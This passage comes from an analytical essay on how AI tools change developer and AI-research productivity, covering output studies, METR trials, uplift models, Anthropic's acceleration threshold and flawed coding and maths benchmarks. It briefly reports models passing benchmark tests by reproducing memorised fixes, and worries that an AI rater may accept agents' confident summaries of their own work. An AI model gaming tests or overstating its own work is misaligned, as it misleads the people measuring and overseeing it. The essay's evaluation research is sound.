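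The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without being detected. The table gives the difference in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and open their own pull requests.

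| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total, relative to before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3× |

So a coding boom of 180%, measured in commits, goes with 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

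[θ · A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how heavily a stage relies on the previous one, and σ measures how easily extra output from that stage can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete column are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines by 3.28, and repeated use of the formula then predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits and, at the end of the chain, 9% more releases. The measured effects were 51%, 36% and 10%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of lines could raise the number of files by only 59%. Supervised agents raised it by 187%, which suggests that they help with later stages as well as typing. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and two adjustable parameters fitted to five points are not a severe test.

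Each total is the sum of the three effects, but the autocomplete estimates come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025. The study never observed one group moving all the way from autocomplete to agents. The percentages are also averages of each developer's percentage change, and less active developers gained the most. If one person goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise only 11%.

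People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found 23% more commits long after adoption. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, but it gives an idea of how large the bias could be.

A more basic problem with counting releases is that a release can contain one new feature or twenty. If developers kept to their old schedule and put more into each release, the count would not reflect the gain. The 30% could therefore understate the increase in what reached users, though 17.3 times surely overstates it.

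The last stage is whether people use the software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome browser extensions also rose sharply. On Google's Android store, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. They measured use by downloads on Android and Chrome and by the number of ratings on iPhones. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

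The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no attention left for them. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also covers only new apps, so it excludes improvements to apps that millions of people already use, as well as software that companies write for themselves.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business-software company over 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools.

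By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's own metric, merged requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31. AI accounted for only part of these increases. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using the AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

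Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and the company handled the difference mostly by automating review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, but only because pull requests grew faster than reverts. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than new features, which rose 2.1-fold. He and colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

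The developers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller requests, but the median request grew from 35 lines to 61. This is evidence against splitting, although wordier AI code would also make requests longer. The gains also started when each developer began using AI, rather than when the target was announced to everyone.

Pull requests per engineer, like any single-factor measure, leaves out spending on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code, the firm's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, though this is still small next to an engineer's pay. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because the firm was keen on AI and had many new projects. In its older code, the gain from adoption was 12% and not statistically significant.

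### METR's attempts at a randomised trial

The developers in both studies chose when to start using AI. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. According to Domenic, who took part, the trial covered 246 tasks, and developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 40%). The developers believed that AI had made them roughly 20% faster.

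The same trial shows how far code volume can diverge from finished work. Kwa reports that, for the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI, pull requests had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed. If we combine his rough central figure of 1.83 with the 19% increase in time per task, lines per hour rose by about 50% while finished tasks per hour fell by 16%. Someone who counted only lines would have concluded that AI greatly increased productivity. These figures are approximate because the two estimates don't cover exactly the same tasks.

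The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR started a new trial that August to update it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) describes the problems with the new trial. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied, and it couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once.

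Dubach, a blogger, reports results from a later trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 25% of her time. If she keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial to be sure of using AI on them, the trial will show no saving.

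METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment and estimated a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions that its author deliberately chose to raise the estimate. The true speedup could still be higher, since nobody observed the missing tasks. Randomised trials of AI coding tools need developers who will accept being assigned to work either with or without AI, and many no longer will.

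### Whether merged code is evidence of useful work

Programmers rejected lines of code as a productivity measure decades ago. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1988 that anybody who counts lines should treat them as spent, not produced. An engineer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job has improved the program, but a count of lines added includes only the 50. Anthropic accepts much of this criticism and calls the 8-times figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It still regards the rise as a sign of acceleration, and it says it doesn't reward people for lines of code.

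The share of code written by AI has a similar problem. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they submit, and would have been surprised by a less than fourfold gain.

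That objection is the main defence of merged code as a measure. Anyone can generate a million lines, but merging them takes up colleagues' time. If a company keeps merging far more code for several quarters, its engineers presumably think most of it is worth that time. This argument has some force, and it makes merged lines better evidence than generated lines. But it depends on how much of their time merging takes, which changed at the company He and colleagues studied.

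As a rough check, multiplying their figures for pull requests per developer by the share with any human review gives about 19 a month before and 30 after, an increase of 1.6 times. Requests with a written comment from a reviewer rose only 12%, from 8.3 to 9.3. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so 12% is too low an estimate of the growth in useful output. But the defence doesn't justify treating the full 2.09-fold increase in requests as useful output.

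Evidence from open-source projects supports this, with complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that do AI research and development. About 80% of requests without traceable AI use had a human reviewer other than the author, and the rate for AI requests was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so it may come from a minority of prolific people. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before coding agents came into use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a human together with AI were closed without explicit review.

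At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck, which suggests that merging code still takes effort there. But an automated Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change, and the essay doesn't say how much of the merged code a person reads closely. The 8-times figure is therefore good evidence that engineers get more done than in 2024, but a poor measure of how much more. Using it to draw conclusions about research adds further uncertainty.

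Better data would settle much of this question. The most obvious data to collect is the number of failures in live software that engineers trace back to recent changes. Failures should be counted per user or per hour of use, because a rate per pull request falls automatically when people open more pull requests.

Companies could also measure rework as the share of merged lines that somebody rewrites or deletes within, say, three months. If that share had risen from 10% to 50% while merged lines rose 8 times, the amount of lasting code would have risen about 4.4 times (8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9). Some rework is harmless now that rewriting takes little effort, so companies would need to look at defects as well.

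Finally, companies could report how many of their new features people use a month or two after launch. For repairs, they could report whether the problem went away. In Anthropic's example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that a complex code migration at Google was six times faster than was possible a year earlier. Both examples are closer to useful output than any count of lines, but each company picked its own, and it is unclear how typical they are. Most large software companies already keep records of failures, deleted lines and feature use, so they could publish them for the same quarters as their code counts.

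## From code volume to research productivity

Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code as they used to, but coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean the company does 8 times as much research. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to calculate how much more research the extra code implies. METR hosts the note, but the conclusions are Kwa's own and some of his colleagues dispute them.

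Kwa estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's total effective output. An uplift of 2 means the tools are as useful as if every researcher did everything, including thinking and writing, twice as fast.

### The basic calculation

Kwa starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists often use when an output needs more than one input:

Y = C^β · N^(1−β)

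Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and changes nothing else, N cancels out when we divide new output by old. Researcher uplift, U, is then:

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is 2.83. The 0.5 is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, uplift would be 1.87. It would be exactly 2 if they spent one-third, and 4.29 if they spent 70%.

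### How easily code replaces other work

The Cobb-Douglas form assumes a particular answer to the question of how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas sets σ at 1. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which Demirer and colleagues also used for the stages between code and release, allows other values:

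Y = [β · C^ρ + (1 − β) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Researchers may also move time into or out of coding once AI makes it faster. Let g be the factor by which AI increases the code written in an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way both before and after AI, then:

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Kwa knows M but not g or σ, so for any assumed σ he can solve the second equation for g and then calculate the uplift.

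| σ | Speed-up of an hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to the other work, so AI must make coding enormously faster for them to produce 8 times as much code. That speed-up frees a lot of time. If code is a good substitute, they shift into coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

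The cancellation is partly luck, because Kwa shows that it is almost exact when M is near 7.4 (the square of e), and 8 is close to that. If code output reached 30 times its old level, the same range of elasticities would give uplifts from 3.5 to 8.5.

Kwa also uses the table to rule out values of σ below 0.5, because he doesn't believe that AI makes coding more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time on it. Demirer and colleagues got the best fit with an elasticity of 0.25, although theirs was between lines of code and human effort within a software project. With that value here, coding would have to be about 270 times faster. Someone who thinks substitution is that hard could instead conclude that engineers are merging far more code than research needs, and that the assumption about sensible use of time is therefore wrong.

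### Easy code, wordy code and code nobody needed

So far every line has counted as equally valuable and equally easy for AI to speed up. Kwa relaxes this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes code. He assumes that AI's speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of its speed-up on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speed-up on low-stakes code implies a 3-fold speed-up on high-stakes code. If each kind took up half of coding time before AI, merging 8 times as many lines means about 12 times as much low-stakes code but only 4 times as much high-stakes code. The value of the code then rises by a factor of about 6.2, and uplift is 2.49. Kwa finds it plausible that low-stakes code took up 30% to 90% of coding time, which puts uplift between 2.66 and 2.33.

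AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that it uses 1.83 times as many. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, for which the basic formula gives an uplift of 2.09. Also accounting for the uneven speed-ups gives a range of 1.84 to 2.08. Across the confidence interval around 1.83, the basic result varies from 1.76 to 2.56.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the code figure by much more than a factor of 2. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025. Output per contributor has more than tripled since then, and anecdotally the newer Claude models are not much wordier. This argument is reasonable, but he acknowledges that people who produce code very quickly may no longer have time to read it, which can let it bloat.

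Some of the new code may add functions that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for visualising the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Tom Cunningham, who commented on the note, calls these "Cadillac tasks". Doing them can be rational, because if AI makes a task 25 times faster, the result needs to be only one twenty-fifth as valuable as ordinary work of the same size to justify the time.

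Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it close to worthless, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code. The basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

### The assumption that matters most

The first of the two remaining assumptions is that researchers use their time in whatever way most advances research. Suppose that AI makes coding 5 times faster, and researchers enjoy it so much that they raise their coding time from 50% to 80%. They would produce 8 times as much code (5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5), but their other work would fall to 40% of its old level. Under Cobb-Douglas, uplift would be only 1.8 (the square root of 8 × 0.4), but someone who saw only the code would calculate 2.83 (the square root of 8).

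The second assumption, that AI gives no help outside coding, makes the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times more productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

The result depends most on the assumption that a line of code keeps the same value. Halving that value lowers uplift to 2, whereas quadrupling the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes uplift by about 6%. The share of time previously spent coding matters about as much as the value of a line, but Anthropic could estimate that share from calendars and interviews. Valuing a line is harder. A company could at least measure wordiness by taking samples of old and new code, deleting everything the programs don't need, and comparing what is left.

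Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. That seems a fair reading of the model, but Rush's figures are no less plausible, and with them the uplift would be well below 2.

### Compute, the omitted input

AI research also needs computing power for experiments and training runs, and making the researchers faster doesn't give them any more of it. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

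research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour means researcher uplift. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). The exponents correspond to the cost shares in growth accounting, but they are based on judgement rather than prices. With a labour exponent of 0.4, research would be 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7, 2.1 times as fast.

Better data could narrow this down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track capital's share of their spending on AI research and how researchers divide their time. Data on researchers' time would also test Kwa's model. If coding now takes up much less of their day than it did, code and other work are probably poor substitutes for each other.

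### Anthropic's doubling threshold

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa thinks this is compatible with his result because he estimated the uplift to researchers, while Anthropic estimated the speed-up of research as a whole, which also depends on compute. By Greenblatt's formula, research would double in speed only once researcher uplift reached about 3.5, which corresponds to about 12 times as much code if β is 0.5.

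When the card came out, the latest full quarter was the first of 2026, when code per contributor was 5.8 times its level in the baseline years. Applying the two formulas gives an uplift of 2.4 and a research speed-up of 1.6, or about 1.4 after correcting for wordiness.

Kwa doesn't find this reassuring. Compute is tripling every year, which by the same formula multiplies research speed by 1.6 annually, and none of that speedup counts as AI-attributable. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would be about 5 times faster when Anthropic reached its threshold.

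The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company commits to as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version of the threshold as two conditions that must both hold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than more compute or other inputs. The first condition is about how fast capabilities improve, so measuring researchers' output isn't enough to show whether it is met. Researchers who get twice as much done may still improve their models by less than twice as much if the remaining improvements are harder to find.

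In August, Anthropic still thought it was below the threshold. Its risk report that month described research as significantly faster thanks to AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In May, an outside review by METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because they drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

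Newer evidence supersedes the April and August statements. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own composite index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public August report understated the acceleration.

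METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), again with a lot of uncertainty. Taken literally, this means AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast (1 plus 80% of the extra 1.0), just under a doubling. So whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling or only be its plausible main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the filing for its stock-market listing.

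The 1.8 is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's model, which used a different kind of evidence. This is weak convergent evidence, because the figures refer to different months, both have wide margins of error, and METR's assessors also had access to data on lines of code.

The assessment also has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The benchmark index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae adds that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly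 how much AI was speeding up research.

Staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 would make research nearly 4 times faster, above the top of METR's range. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company.

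### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure that doesn't depend on code. The index is meant to show the public how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. By its headline figure, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from under 1% in February.

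The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels. At level 0 AI has no part in the work. At level 3 it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution by itself. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

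A task therefore counts as "led" by Claude even if a person chose the research question, assigned the task and checked the result. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude chooses the topics of a quarter of its research.

Anthropic assigned the levels by having its own models rate the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model might give another model too much credit, or accept an agent's confident summary of its own work without checking it. The share of work at level 4 was below 1% in February, so if the same rater was using similar records then, it can't have wrongly raised many tasks to that level. This gives some reassurance, but less if agents now write more of the records.

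The change may also look more sudden than it was. Suppose AI's contribution to a typical task grows steadily from 45% to 55%. If raters read "most of a task" as more than half, many tasks would move from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months, even though the work had changed little.

Like AI's share of code, the 26% of work that Claude leads can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If that work used to take 26% of staff time and now takes none, the company could do its old workload in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35. But if researchers still run the same 100 projects as before, while Claude leads another 35 that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude's share is also 26% (35 ÷ 135) and the old work is no faster. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how Anthropic weights tasks and whether people would have done them anyway.

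People still extrapolate the index. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The projection may turn out right, but a trend in who does the work is weak evidence about how fast the work goes.

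### Whether the gains compound

If AI makes research twice as fast and its help then stops growing, progress continues at a higher but constant rate. A feedback loop that keeps accelerating progress requires each better model to speed up work on the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

For example, suppose that each step of progress, meaning the amount a year produced at the old pace, makes research 20% more productive. If each step also makes the next one 20% harder, the pace stays the same. If it makes the next one only 10% harder, the pace rises by about 9% with each step (1.20 ÷ 1.10), so each step takes less time than the last. A small change in either percentage can determine whether progress speeds up, and neither code counts nor the automation index measures how much harder each step becomes.

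METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate since October 2025 with the average rate before it, so it can't show whether the newer rate is still rising. Other findings suggest that the acceleration is compounding. METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed a lot in late 2025 but that AI accounts for most of the speed-up now. Its researchers also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though they aren't confident about this because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, and she calls this the naive extrapolation.

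A direct test would compare the rate of improvement over successive half-years on the same set of tasks. The current data would give a very imprecise answer, because even the full-year estimate ranges from 1.5 to 2.8.

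## Benchmark scores: the tasks, the grading and the resources used

Much of the public evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster comes from benchmark scores. The headline number is usually the share of a benchmark's tasks that a system passes. Evaluators have to choose the tasks, decide what counts as a pass and limit how much computing the system can use. Each of these choices can move a score by tens of percentage points even if the model stays the same.

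### Choosing the tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier, is the broadest evidence on how researchers build them. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A small OpenAI model screened out most of these as off topic. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

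| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Draws at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people define differently. About 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

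These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which now supply many of the headline scores.

About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some tasks from whatever datasets were easy to get. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score on them poorly predicts how it will do on problems with large numbers, where language models do worse.

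Few benchmark scores come with an estimate of uncertainty, even though many benchmarks are small. If a system passes 80% of 500 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.5 points either way, and with 48 tasks it is about 11 points. Even these intervals assume the tasks are a random sample of all tasks of that kind, which they rarely are.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample tasks representatively, explain the limits of reused data, check for contamination (test problems that appear in a model's training data), report uncertainty, study the errors models make, and justify the benchmark's validity. Applying these recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, they judge it generally valid for school maths but want more clarity when people read its scores as "logical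 reasoning". An error analysis would show whether models fail at the reasoning or at reading the question.

Even taken together, benchmarks can leave some capabilities untested. Caban cites a study that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Hallucination, where a model presents falsehoods as fact, accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself.

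Two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, show how much the choice of tasks can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested it on 68 problems from a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, and it scored 3%. Readers could draw opposite conclusions from these two scores about whether AI can do research mathematics. Bloom picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, so the model would probably score higher than 3% on open Erdős problems in general.

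### Correct solutions that fail

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, each based on a real issue in an open-source Python project. A model receives the issue and the code from before the human fix, but not the tests used for grading, and writes a change to the code. The change passes if the tests that came with the human fix now succeed and the older tests still do.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that many faulty problems got through. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests import a function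 called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't ask for. In one of these, the original fix dealt with three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but it audited only those that o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. Unfair tests are most likely to turn up among such problems. The 82 faulty problems it found make up 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier put the rate at 5% to 10%, and it now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

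A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, so greater skill could raise it only slightly. But a model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, which it had apparently learned from the project's release notes. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced original fixes or problem details word for word on some tasks.

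OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire the benchmark because, as METR notes, Anthropic's models have led on it for most of its history. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, and it later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken (27% of all public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two and assumes that the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

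The best score provides a rough check on the engineers' figures. For 9.4% of the tasks, their main complaint was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which makes a task easier to pass. Subtracting these from the 34.1% of tasks the engineers flagged leaves about 25% where a correct solution could fail. A model that solved everything else would score about 75%, but the best score was 80.3%. Either the leading model passed some unfair tasks through luck or memory, or the engineers judged the tasks too harshly.

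Wrong answer keys are a problem in mathematics too. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined closely | Faulty | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
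| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 82 | 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems, with AI help | 147 | 42% |

FrontierMath's auditors looked at everything, so this table doesn't show that it was the worst of the three. Its errors could still have had a large effect on scores. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%.

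### Wrong solutions that pass

An audit of only the problems a model fails will miss bad solutions that pass the tests. Caban reports an extreme case in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking benchmark.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of people who maintain the code. METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 pull requests by five AI models and decide whether they would merge each one. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

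Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rate averaged 24 points below the benchmark score (35 points without the adjustment), and roughly half of the test-passing solutions would not have been merged.

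Some changes were rejected over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference couldn't be distinguished from noise when it included only models that had been the best at their release.

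METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often correct solutions fail. METR's maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and would have merged a solution to only one of them (3.7%), though with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two organisations also measured different things, since OpenAI looked for tests that a correct solution could fail, while METR looked for failed solutions that were good enough to merge. A solution that fails an unfair test may still be too poorly written to merge.

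If somebody measured both kinds of error on representative samples, correcting the score would be simple:

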